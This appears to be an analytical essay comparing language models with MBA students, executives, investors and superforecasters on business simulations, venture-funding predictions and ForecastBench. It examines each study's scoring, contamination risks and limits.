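Advice on how to win Back Bay Battery is easy to find in public teaching materials. Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain the simulation and how to win it. Four gave detailed answers that matched those materials, so contamination was a serious risk.

The researchers masked the case to make it harder for the model to recognize. A program replaced identifying names before the text reached the model, so the company became EnergyCo, the older batteries became the AeroBond Matrix and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. The measures of performance also got new names. The researchers reworded the opening briefing without changing its information. As in GENSTRAT, models could still use general knowledge, such as the theory of disruption.

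To check whether the disguise worked, the researchers asked the same six models about the "EnergyCo" simulation. Four made up a description of it, and two responded that they had no information about it. None gave advice that would have helped.

This check shows that the new name alone does not prompt a model to recall the old solution, but the full briefing still might. The briefing describes a battery company with an ageing product, a promising new one and too little money for both. A model might recognise that situation whatever the names, just as Claude recognised a "classic false belief task" in a theory-of-mind story with new characters and objects. A stricter test would be to show a model the disguised briefing and ask whether it resembles a case the model knows.

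Allen and McDonald argue that any remaining leak would probably affect the overall level of the scores more than the differences between models. That is not certain, because only four of the six models described the original case accurately, and a leak might help those four more than the others. But a leak would be an odd explanation for the study's most surprising result, that newer models did worse than older ones.

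### Results against MBA students

Allen and McDonald ran hundreds of simulations with 21 proprietary models and 13 open ones, which anyone can download. Their program gave each model the year's information as text and entered the model's 14 numbers into the simulation. If the numbers were in the wrong format or exceeded the budget, the model could try again up to three times. The standard prompt asked the model to "make the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year" and did not mention a goal.

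The researchers measured three outcomes:

- total profit over the whole simulation, as a sign of how well the player managed the existing business
- total revenue, leaving out supercapacitor sales in the final year to avoid counting them twice
- supercapacitor revenue in the final year, as a sign of the company's prospects

Each outcome is scored on a linear scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. The composite score is the simple average of the three outcome scores.

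OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, came first on the composite score. The next three places went to o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in that order. All four beat the average first attempt of 249 MBA students, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below it. Open models generally did much worse than proprietary ones and did not improve steadily over time.

The more powerful models of mid-2025 also did worse than the average student, although they scored higher on general benchmarks. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits but earned little from supercapacitors. In December 2025 the researchers added several newer models, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 showed the same decline in composite score.

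GPT-5 justified a pause in supercapacitor research by citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited "preserving our limited capital for the core business". Both reasons make sense for a single year, since the technology was slow to develop and few customers wanted it yet, but Christensen blamed this kind of reasoning for the failure of successful companies. The mid-2025 models also tended to lose their simulated jobs earlier, which reduced their total revenue.

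The student average was not a very high standard. Students earned a mean total profit of $62.1 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million. For 249 students, that implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so individual results varied widely. A model could beat the average by avoiding disastrous results, without playing as well as a good student.

Priming from their course probably raised the students' scores, but they had to find the information on several screens, while the program gave the models all of it. Students in the later classes could have consulted ChatGPT despite instructions not to, but 169 of the 249 students played in 2018 or 2020, before it existed. Allen and McDonald reached nearly the same conclusions whichever classes they used.

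*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, cites the study as a case of models outperforming people. Several models, including o3-mini, did beat the average MBA student's first attempt, but the paper doesn't mention that some of the strongest general-purpose models of 2025 lost to the same students.

### The effect of goals, rules and weights

Allen and McDonald chose not to give the models a goal because real managers also have to decide what to aim for. But this makes a low score hard to interpret, because a model that maximizes profit and neglects growth may have reasoned well about a goal that the composite score only partly rewards. Students might have guessed from their course that growth in the new technology mattered.

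The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with a prompt that told models to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. Separately, they ran the simulation in its basic mode, in which managers cannot lose their jobs.

| Version | Leading models | GPT-5 and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, managers can lose their jobs | o3-mini came first | High profit, little supercapacitor revenue, below the student average |
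| Prompt stresses the new technology, managers can lose their jobs | Newer models generally did better than older ones, but the overall average fell | Slightly better than with the standard prompt |
| Standard prompt, managers cannot lose their jobs | GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse | High profit, little supercapacitor revenue |

Misunderstanding the goal can explain at most part of GPT-5's poor performance, because a clear instruction helped only slightly. Even with that instruction, GPT-5 did worse than smaller models had done with the standard prompt.

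Allen and McDonald suggest that newer models follow instructions more literally, which makes them rigid when the instructions are vague. But the new prompt had a larger effect on some of the older models. For example, o3-mini seems to have taken the prompt at least as literally as GPT-5 did, focusing so heavily on supercapacitors that it sacrificed the profits of the existing business and lost its job much earlier.

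The researchers also speculate that tuning recent models for coding, science and chat has made them worse at handling uncertainty. The experiment cannot test this, because the models differ in many other ways, including size and training data. GPT-5.2's first place in basic mode also suggests that not every new model had this weakness.

According to a note in the paper, o3-mini's success often came less from bold investment than from conservative prices, which made it less likely to lose its job. In many runs it invested very little in supercapacitors and still earned about $50 million from them in the final year. When the researchers removed the threat of dismissal, it lost this advantage. Staying in business is part of good management, but o3-mini was not following the balanced strategy that the exercise teaches.

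The ranking also depends on the weights in the composite score. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, while another scores 0.6 for all three. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.6 to about 0.47. If profit counted for 70 per cent and the other outcomes for 15 per cent each, the first would win by about 0.71 to 0.6. The two would tie if profit counted for about 54 per cent and the other outcomes shared the rest equally.

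Weighting the three outcomes equally favours growth more than it appears to. Across the models' runs, final supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit, so a model that neglected supercapacitors tended to do badly on two of the three outcomes.

A single extreme result can also change how much each outcome affects the composite score. If the best run earns $100 million from supercapacitors and the worst earns nothing, a model that earns $50 million scores 0.5. If another run then earns $500 million, the same model's score falls to 0.1. The other results are then close together near the bottom of the scale, so differences in supercapacitor revenue affect the ranking less. Allen and McDonald warn that the composite score is only meaningful within one dataset and recommend reading it alongside the three outcomes.

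The new technology in the simulation always rewards a player who invests in it early and well, a problem that no choice of weights can solve. Real companies also face new technologies that never become good enough to sell. A player who habitually backs anything new could do well in this simulation but bankrupt a real company. Distinguishing judgement from habit would require versions in which the supercapacitor fails and the early warning signs are different. The researchers propose something similar, a family of simulations with randomly generated conditions.

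Allen and McDonald have published their code, so other researchers can run the original simulation on newer models. Their results page, *BBB Benchmark*, reports steady improvement followed by a decline among the latest models tested. The newest models in the published study date from late 2025, so the decline does not show how current models would perform.

### The Cambridge car-industry simulation

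Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shahzad Ansari and Amal Zahra of Cambridge Judge Business School ran an experiment with both students and practising executives. It involved 344 people and took place between February and July 2024, according to the school's *New research* (2024). They published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* as "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs".

The participants were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each ran a car company in a simplified version of the American market. The game drew on real data about car sales, prices and the economy, including the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. Every round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to increase the company's market value and keep their jobs for as long as possible, and a virtual board fired those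 who missed its targets.

GPT-4o took over after the people had finished. The researchers compared it with the two best students and two executives, whom heise online's *AI as boss* describes as the two best managers. GPT-4o beat them on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars while controlling costs, and overtook the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead.

However, the board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best students. The game included sudden shocks, such as a market collapse during the pandemic, that changed demand, lowered prices and disrupted supplies. The students had prepared by avoiding rigid contracts, keeping stocks low and growing cautiously. After early successes, GPT-4o kept pursuing growth and profit until a shock hit. The executives made the same mistake and also lost their jobs sooner than the students (The Lowdown Blog, *Can Gen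 AI Really Outperform Human CEOs*, 2024).

GPT-4o therefore outperformed people on only part of the goal. It was better at building a valuable company but worse at keeping its job. The shocks were the part of the game most like strategy under deep uncertainty, because a player had to give up some growth to prepare for an event that might not happen.

GPT-4o may even have failed to use helpful information from its training data. That data is unlikely to have included a guide to winning the game, which belonged to a private company, but it did cover the pandemic. Everyone else who played in 2024 also knew about the pandemic, and any player who recognised the period from the game's data could have prepared for the collapse.

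The comparison group had only four people, too few to show how often GPT-4o would beat a competent manager. The two students were the best of a large group, but the executives are less informative because there were only two of them and they worked in banking rather than the car industry.

The researchers also had a commercial interest in the subject. Mudassir founded Strategize.inc, which designed the game, and Zahra worked there. The article discloses that the company made the game and was developing similar simulations for corporations and governments. The researchers reported GPT-4o's failure, which suggests that they did not hide unfavourable results, but an independent group would need to repeat the experiment with more executives and newer models.

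GPT-4o also beat the student average in Back Bay Battery, so its different results in the two games may reflect what each game rewards. In the battery simulation, the old business declines early enough for a player to respond, and the best preparation is to invest in something new, whereas in the car game it was to hold back. A model that consistently favors growth would tend to do well in the first game and badly in the second, even if it reasoned equally well in both. Newer models that were too cautious in the battery simulation might have survived longer in the car game.

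### Running shops and start-ups

Researchers have also tested whether models can manage a small business through hundreds of routine decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model's score is its final net worth, which includes its cash, money still in the machine, and unsold products valued at wholesale. The task requires little strategic insight, but an ordering mistake can cause trouble weeks later.

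For comparison, one person did the task for five hours through a chat interface, using the same tools and writing the same kinds of messages as a model would. The person sold 344 items and finished with $844.05. This person led all the models on one of the paper's measures, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Claude led on another. Even the best models sold nothing in some runs.

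Backlund and Petersson tested only one person, once, so they could not measure how much people vary or how an experienced shopkeeper would do. They think people would vary much less than the models did, which is plausible because most adults would notice that a vending machine had stopped selling anything.

Andon Labs, which created the test, has since made it longer and more competitive. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and has an Arena version in which several models compete, each with its own machine. The Arena comes closer to testing strategic reasoning in the narrower sense because a model's best price may depend on what its rivals charge. Other groups have built similar tests around online stores and a supermarket.

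A final bank balance does not show why a model succeeded or failed. A model may go bankrupt because it chose a bad market or because it forgot to reorder stock. *AutoVend* therefore measures different parts of the work separately and tracks how performance changes over time and as the business grows. This would help distinguish poor strategy from careless execution.

The designers of a newer test, in which models run a start-up for 500 simulated days, see another weakness in Vending-Bench. A language model plays the suppliers, so an agent might get a better deal by making promises no real supplier would believe. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that the start-up test uses fixed rules instead. In this test, competitors raise customers' expectations, tastes change, and a business cycle affects how much people will pay.

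Only three of the 14 models tested ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with: Claude Fable 5 ($47.15 million), Claude Opus 4.8 ($27.8 million) and GPT-5.5 ($21.3 million). Many of the others went bankrupt. Nearly all could write valid commands and database queries, so their main difficulty was keeping to a coherent strategy as conditions changed.

These results are from the best runs, but a company that puts a model in charge cannot choose the best of several attempts afterwards. In a later set of results that included GPT-5.6 Sol, every model did worse than a program that followed fixed rules. Whoever wrote the rules may have known how the simulation worked, an advantage no real entrepreneur has. Even so, the result resembles Tetlock's finding that simple rules outperformed political experts. Neither set of results includes a human score, so a profit of $46 million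 could be far above or far below what an experienced founder would make.

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a version of Claude ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A second phase with newer models and better software went more smoothly, although employees could still talk the model into bad deals. Many of them enjoyed trying, so they tested it harder than most customers would, but they were much less of a threat than a competitor with money at stake.

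## Predicting which new ventures will succeed

Csaszar and colleagues ran a tournament in late 2025 that used real ventures, unlike the business simulations. While fundraising was still under way, models and people had to predict which ventures would raise the most money. The team circulated a draft of the results in February 2026.

### The Kickstarter tournament

On Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, the public pledges money to help bring proposed products to market. The researchers chose the 30 American technology projects closest to their deadlines that had funding goals of at least $10,000 and launched after the training data of every model in the study ended. The projects included a ring for controlling a computer, a modular vacuum cleaner and an app for finding basketball games.

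GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into a summary of about 500 words covering the product, the team and the risks. The summaries omitted the venture's name, the funding goal, the money raised so far and any mention of Kickstarter. Models and people therefore had the same information, and a Google search rarely led back to the original page. But the summaries left out the pictures, which real backers could see and which may help people judge a product's appeal.

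Nineteen models each compared all 435 pairs of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time in case a model favoured whichever project came first. In each of its 870 comparisons, a model wrote a short analysis and then predicted which project would raise more money. For each model, the researchers ranked the projects by how many of their 58 comparisons they won.

Everyone made their predictions within 72 hours, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive. Three campaigns were due to close within those 72 hours, but no model could have been trained on their results. Contamination is therefore not a serious concern. The models' training data probably covered many earlier Kickstarter campaigns, but that is legitimate background knowledge that an investor could also have.

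The 346 managers recruited online each judged three pairs of projects for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus. Most of the 870 comparisons therefore had only one judge each, and the researchers combined them into a crowd ranking. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera. Each received $400, and the most accurate received another $400.

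### Three ways to score a ranking

Suppose that five ventures raise the amounts below, and that two forecasters, Mia and Noor, ranked them beforehand.

| Venture | Money raised | True rank | Mia's rank | Noor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | $40,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | $5,000 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | $1,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a forecaster puts in the right order. Suppose Mia and Noor each rank five ventures, A to E, which form ten pairs. Mia gets two pairs wrong, A–B and D–E. Noor also gets two wrong, by putting B and C above A. Both score 80 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

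Rank correlation runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and guessing scores about 0. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of ventures and d is the difference between a venture's predicted and true ranks. Mia's squared differences add up to 4, so she scores 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Noor's add up to 6, so she scores only 0.7, because squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones.

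Value capture measures how much money a forecaster's top picks raised, as a share of what the best possible picks would have raised. The best two ventures here together raised $140,000. Mia's top two are the same ventures, so she captures 100 per cent. Noor's top two, B and C, raised $50,000, so she captures 36 per cent. In the tournament, Csaszar and colleagues calculated value capture for each forecaster's top five.

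### The results

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Value capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd ranking from 346 managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

With only 30 projects, a rank correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck. The crowd and the weakest investor therefore did no better than chance by this measure. Several models scored above 0.6, and all 19 averaged 0.51.

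The evidence that Gemini beat the managers is strong. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.001). The evidence that Gemini beat the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063). It meets the 10 per cent threshold that the researchers used, but not the usual 5 per cent. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the investor was the best of only three people, so luck had more opportunity to raise Gemini's score. However, even the average model scored slightly higher than the best investor.

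The size of that gap is also unclear because the paper puts the best investor's pairwise accuracy at 67 per cent in the results but at about 60 per cent in the introduction and discussion. The lower figure also appears in publicity from two of the researchers' universities, Smelser's (2026) *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* The higher figure is more plausible, since the investor's rank correlation of 0.45 would normally go with an accuracy of about 65 per cent. Gemini's lead was therefore probably about 12 percentage points rather than 19.

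### Were the investors a fair test of human skill?

The statistical tests account for chance in which projects the researchers sampled, but not in which people they recruited. The three investors' scores range from 0.04 to 0.45, so it is hard to predict how a fourth would score. The investors had relevant experience, but the paper reports no record of successful investments, so the study does not show that Gemini would beat a venture capitalist with a long history of good choices.

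The investors also had a harder task because they had to rank 30 projects at once, which Csaszar and colleagues describe as error-prone. The models chose between two projects at a time, and the tournament combined their choices into a ranking. The managers also compared projects in pairs, but each saw only six projects. Some of the human disadvantage may therefore come from the procedure.

A larger human sample is feasible. In *Learning Strategic Representations*, Heshmati and Csaszar (2023) had 2,269 MBA students judge Kickstarter start-ups from four-minute videos. Students were better at telling successes from failures after a strategy course than before it, so people can apparently improve at this kind of task. But the study used only four start-ups, and a convincing comparison would need many ventures and many experienced investors.

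### A simple rule for comparison

The tournament included no simple statistical rule to compare with the models, although such rules beat Tetlock's political experts. Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, so one obvious rule is to always choose the physical product. This would have given the right answer for 192 of the 221 pairs that contained one of each. With a coin toss for the other pairs, the rule's expected accuracy would be about 69 per cent, slightly above the best investor's.

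This rule also works in a second sample that the researchers collected a few weeks later, where it orders 140 of 168 mixed pairs correctly. It is therefore less likely to be a rule that only fits results already known. Part of the models' advantage may come from knowing that people who back technology projects prefer gadgets to apps. That knowledge is useful but much narrower than a general ability to predict business success.

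The rule alone cannot explain Gemini's overall score. Even if Gemini had followed it for every mixed pair, it would still have needed to get about 71 per cent of the remaining pairs right to reach that score.

Comparison with a statistical model trained on past campaigns would be a harder test for language models. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (2024), a fairly simple linear model trained on 56,818 Kickstarter campaigns explained about 46 per cent of the variation in funding among campaigns it had not seen. That score is not directly comparable with the tournament's, partly because the data included projects outside technology. Running such a model on the tournament's 30 projects would show how much a language model adds to ordinary statistics.

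### Two projects with most of the money

The crowd's ranking was barely better than chance, yet its top five picks captured 85 per cent of the available value, against 50 per cent for the best investor. This was possible because a few projects raised most of the money. The 30 projects raised about $1.33 million, and the five that raised the most accounted for 88 per cent of it. The computer ring raised $481,926, or 41 per cent of those five projects' total, and the vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, or 37 per cent.

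Anyone with both products in their top five would score at least 78 per cent, while the maximum was 66 per cent with only one of them and 27 per cent with neither. The results therefore fall into two groups, with twelve forecasters above 83 per cent and everyone else at 50 per cent or less. The crowd evidently picked both products and the best investor only one. Replacing the investor's least valuable pick with the missing product would have raised the investor's score by more than 30 percentage points.

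The crowd's high score and the investor's low score are therefore weak evidence of how well managers or investors can pick successful ventures, and the same is true of the models' scores. The paper's discussion compares the models that captured over 83 per cent with "the best human", who captured 50 per cent, but omits the crowd.

Value capture is still close to what investors care about. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average venture capital firm considers 200 ventures and invests in four, so it earns nothing from ranking the other 196 correctly. But a reliable comparison of investors and models on this measure would need many more than 30 projects, because so few projects become very successful.

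### Combining people and models

Averaging several forecasts often improves accuracy because the forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out. Csaszar and colleagues tried this by putting each forecaster's scores on a common scale and adding them up. The combined scores of Gemini and the best investor had a rank correlation of 0.67, lower than the 0.74 for Gemini alone. No other pairing of a person with a model helped either.

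A weaker forecaster is more likely to improve a combined forecast when its predictions differ from the stronger forecaster's. If two forecasters' predictions have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation of roughly (r₁ + r₂)/√(2 + 2c) with the outcome. The combined score of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58 for Gemini and the investor. At that level of agreement, the investor added almost nothing that Gemini had missed. If c had been 0.2 and their individual scores had stayed the same, their combined score would have been about 0.77, higher than either alone. An investor with different knowledge could therefore improve a model's ranking even if they were less accurate than the model.

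Combining models did little better than using Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, but the gain of 0.03 could easily be luck, and every larger group scored below Gemini. Gemini is a demanding benchmark, however, because nobody knew beforehand that it would come first. A company choosing in advance might reasonably prefer to average several models rather than risk picking a poor one.

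Running the same model repeatedly is even less useful, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. When the researchers ran four of the weaker models ten times each on their second sample, the correlation fell by about 0.01 on average. If runs correlate at 0.9 with one another, ten of them contain about as much information as 1.1 independent runs.

Csaszar and his co-authors warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a more accurate machine forecast makes it worse. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar told Smelser. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it combined rankings that people and models had made separately. No investor read Gemini's analysis, looked for errors in it or investigated a project further. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ if people and models worked together during the forecast.

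### Differences between models

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished near the bottom of the 19 models despite high scores on most general benchmarks, so a user who chose the most capable model by reputation could have ended up with one of the worst forecasters in the study. Google's small Gemma 3 4B also outperformed the much larger 27B version.

The second sample, 26 projects that closed in November and December 2025, shows how stable these differences were. Only models took part. GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63. Scores were generally lower than in the first sample, partly because more projects raised almost nothing. The two totals were within $100 of each other in 15 per cent of pairs, compared with 5 per cent in the first sample, and the order of such pairs is largely luck.

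The models' positions in the two samples had a rank correlation of about 0.54, so past performance was a useful but unreliable guide to which model would do well next. The second sample confirms that models can predict fundraising, but it had no human participants, so it cannot confirm that models do this better than people. No independent group appears to have repeated the tournament with people by October 2026, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

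### From fundraising to strategy

A Kickstarter total measures how much people will pledge for a product that may not exist yet. The founders still have to make it, deliver it and earn a profit. *Entrepreneurial Learning and Strategic Foresight* (Peterson and Wu, 2021), a study of 722 crowdfunded projects, found that founders missed their planned delivery dates by nearly six more weeks with each successive project, apparently because they kept finding ways to improve the product and so made it more complicated. The tournament did not ask models or people to predict such problems.

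The projects' backers decided the outcome within weeks, and the forecasts could not affect it. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that strategy often involves longer horizons, an organisation's ability to carry out its own plans, and rivals who respond. For example, a model might correctly predict that customers will like a new heat pump but fail to predict that an established manufacturer will respond by halving its prices.

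Participants in the tournament only had to say which project would raise more money, but investors also have to consider price. A venture that everyone expects to succeed may be a poor investment because its shares already cost too much.

Felin's objection, that strategists succeed by forming new theories, is also largely untested, because participants in the tournament only compared ideas they were given. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may not have required much theory-building, and say they are not claiming a "chess moment" for strategy, comparable to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. NYU Stern goes further, suggesting that AI "may already surpass human judgment in core strategic tasks". The tournament supports that claim only for screening crowdfunding projects from short written descriptions, and only in comparison with the people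 who took part.

### Other tests on start-ups and acquisitions

Most other tests of venture prediction use past ventures whose outcomes are already known. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 9,000 anonymised profiles of past founders and asked which founders had succeeded. By the paper's definition, 1.9 per cent of start-ups in a broad market index succeed. The success rate for the start-up programme Y Combinator was 1.7 times that of the index, and the rate for leading venture capital firms was 2.9 times, or about 5.5 per cent.

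*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of the founders GPT-5 picked were successful. This figure is comparable with the leading firms' much lower success rates only if successes are as rare in the test as in the real market. GPT-5 also picked very few founders, and its score on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage implies that it identified only about 4 per cent of those who succeeded.

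The researchers removed identifying details and report that this cut the risk of recognising a founder by more than 90 per cent. Some risk remains, and a model that recognises a famous founder can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. The data can also contain hindsight. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) tests predictions about start-ups as if they had just been founded, but some of its descriptions include text from the companies' present-day websites. The website of a company that changed direction and survived will describe the product that eventually sold, which the founders may not have thought of at the start. The Kickstarter tournament avoided this problem.

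The closest study of acquisitions used a traditional machine-learning method, not a language model. Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, trained a program on 10,590 deals from 1976 to 2012 and had it predict how the stock market would react to 2,647 later ones. In 57.8 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted whether the buyer's shares would do better or worse than expected. But the reaction was positive in 57.6 per cent of those deals, so always predicting a positive reaction would have been almost as accurate.

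The program was more useful for deciding which deals to avoid. If buyers had skipped every deal with a negative prediction, their combined gain in market value would have risen from about $67 billion to $81 billion. However, no managers or bankers made forecasts for comparison, and investors' first reaction to an acquisition may not reflect how well the two companies will work together.

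## Forecasting world events compared with superforecasters

The Kickstarter tournament compared models with three investors whose past accuracy nobody had measured. Superforecasters are a harder comparison because they earned that title through their forecasting scores. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as leading human forecasters on questions about elections, company results and interest rates. It is less clear how much of the systems' accuracy comes from judgement and how much from reading market prices.

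### The Brier score

Forecasters give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so researchers usually grade them with a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose Rosa gives an 80 per cent chance that the European Central Bank will cut interest rates next month, and a 30 per cent chance that a certain prime minister will resign by December. The bank cuts rates and the prime minister stays. Rosa's squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her Brier score, the average of the two, is 0.065.

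Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Karl correctly gave the rate cut 100 per cent, but he also gave the resignation 80 per cent, which brought his score to 0.32. He would have done better by saying 50 per cent to both. Because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, forecasters do best on average when they state the probability they believe.

A Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster answers, because even a forecaster with perfect judgement won't average 0 when outcomes are uncertain. If events of some kind have a 70 per cent chance of happening, the best possible average is 0.21, which a forecaster gets by always saying 70 per cent. For events with a 95 per cent chance, the best possible average is about 0.05.

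### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is a scientific adviser, runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that this removes the risk of contamination.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from four public forecasting sites, including Polymarket, where people bet money. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The two halves count equally towards the overall score. Questions are about outcomes between a week and ten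 years ahead, so most of those already resolved are short-term.

The human scores come from a single round in July 2024 with 39 superforecasters. The institute uses the median of their forecasts on each question. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis by a forum writer using the name Dominus (2026), reports that the answers to 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions were known by August 2026. Current AI systems have not answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered.

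To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market price implied a 60 per cent chance of an event that didn't happen. The difficulty is 0.36, so a forecaster who said 50 per cent has an adjusted score of 0.25 − 0.36, or −0.11. On another question, the market price implied a 10 per cent chance, a second forecaster said 20 per cent, and the event didn't happen. The second forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.01, or +0.03, which is worse than the first forecaster's despite the smaller error, because the market price was more accurate than the second forecast. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other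 forecasters did.

In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score. The adjustment works best if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market when the market is unsure. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted market score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the uneven advantage can't explain much of the result.

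### From a gap to parity

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that in January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. The best systems scored 0.102, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the correct outcome a 68 per cent chance. A forecaster who always gave it 71 per cent would match the superforecasters.

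Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, so AI systems were improving by about 0.015 points a year. At that rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Bastani and colleagues separately projected June 2026 for dataset questions and August 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall projection. This may be because different systems lead on each type of question, but the mismatch also suggests that the projections were rough.

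The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values don't rule out equal accuracy or establish it, since a test on a limited number of questions can miss a real difference.

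AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before.

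The announcement came with several caveats. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link between the questions they answered and current ones becomes less reliable with time. Many confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being better. The results could also change as more answers become known. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

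The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell between April and August 2026, from 80.3 to 75.6. They had led the best AI system, which scored 75.8 in April, but trailed Cassi, which scored 76.6 in August. These scores use the Brier Index, which the leaderboard adopted in March 2026. It is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and constant guesses of 50 per cent score 50. The superforecasters' forecasts were two years old, and their adjusted score had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion to the Brier Index, which adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score. That average had risen by 37 per cent.

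The same conversion lowered everyone's index, so the scores understate how much AI systems improved. In April the best system scored slightly lower than a forecaster would have by submitting the market price on the due date. In August Cassi scored about four points above that level.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' services to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of language models. Its objections still need an answer, and the institute had already conceded some of them.

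The main criticism, made in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compared improving machines with a "frozen" sample of people from 2024. The institute acknowledges the problem and intends its new round to address it. Good Judgment replies that another round with the same design would only postpone the problem.

It also argues that the study did not show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, on many questions and with little time, and rarely updated their forecasts. In the original Good Judgment Project, teams consistently outperformed individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* estimates that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while a basic job for a client involves at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The institute's July announcement does not address teamwork. ForecastBench therefore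 provides little evidence about whether AI could match the service that Good Judgment sells.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing one model with the median forecast of a group of people favours the people. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy, but the leading AI systems also combine several forecasts.

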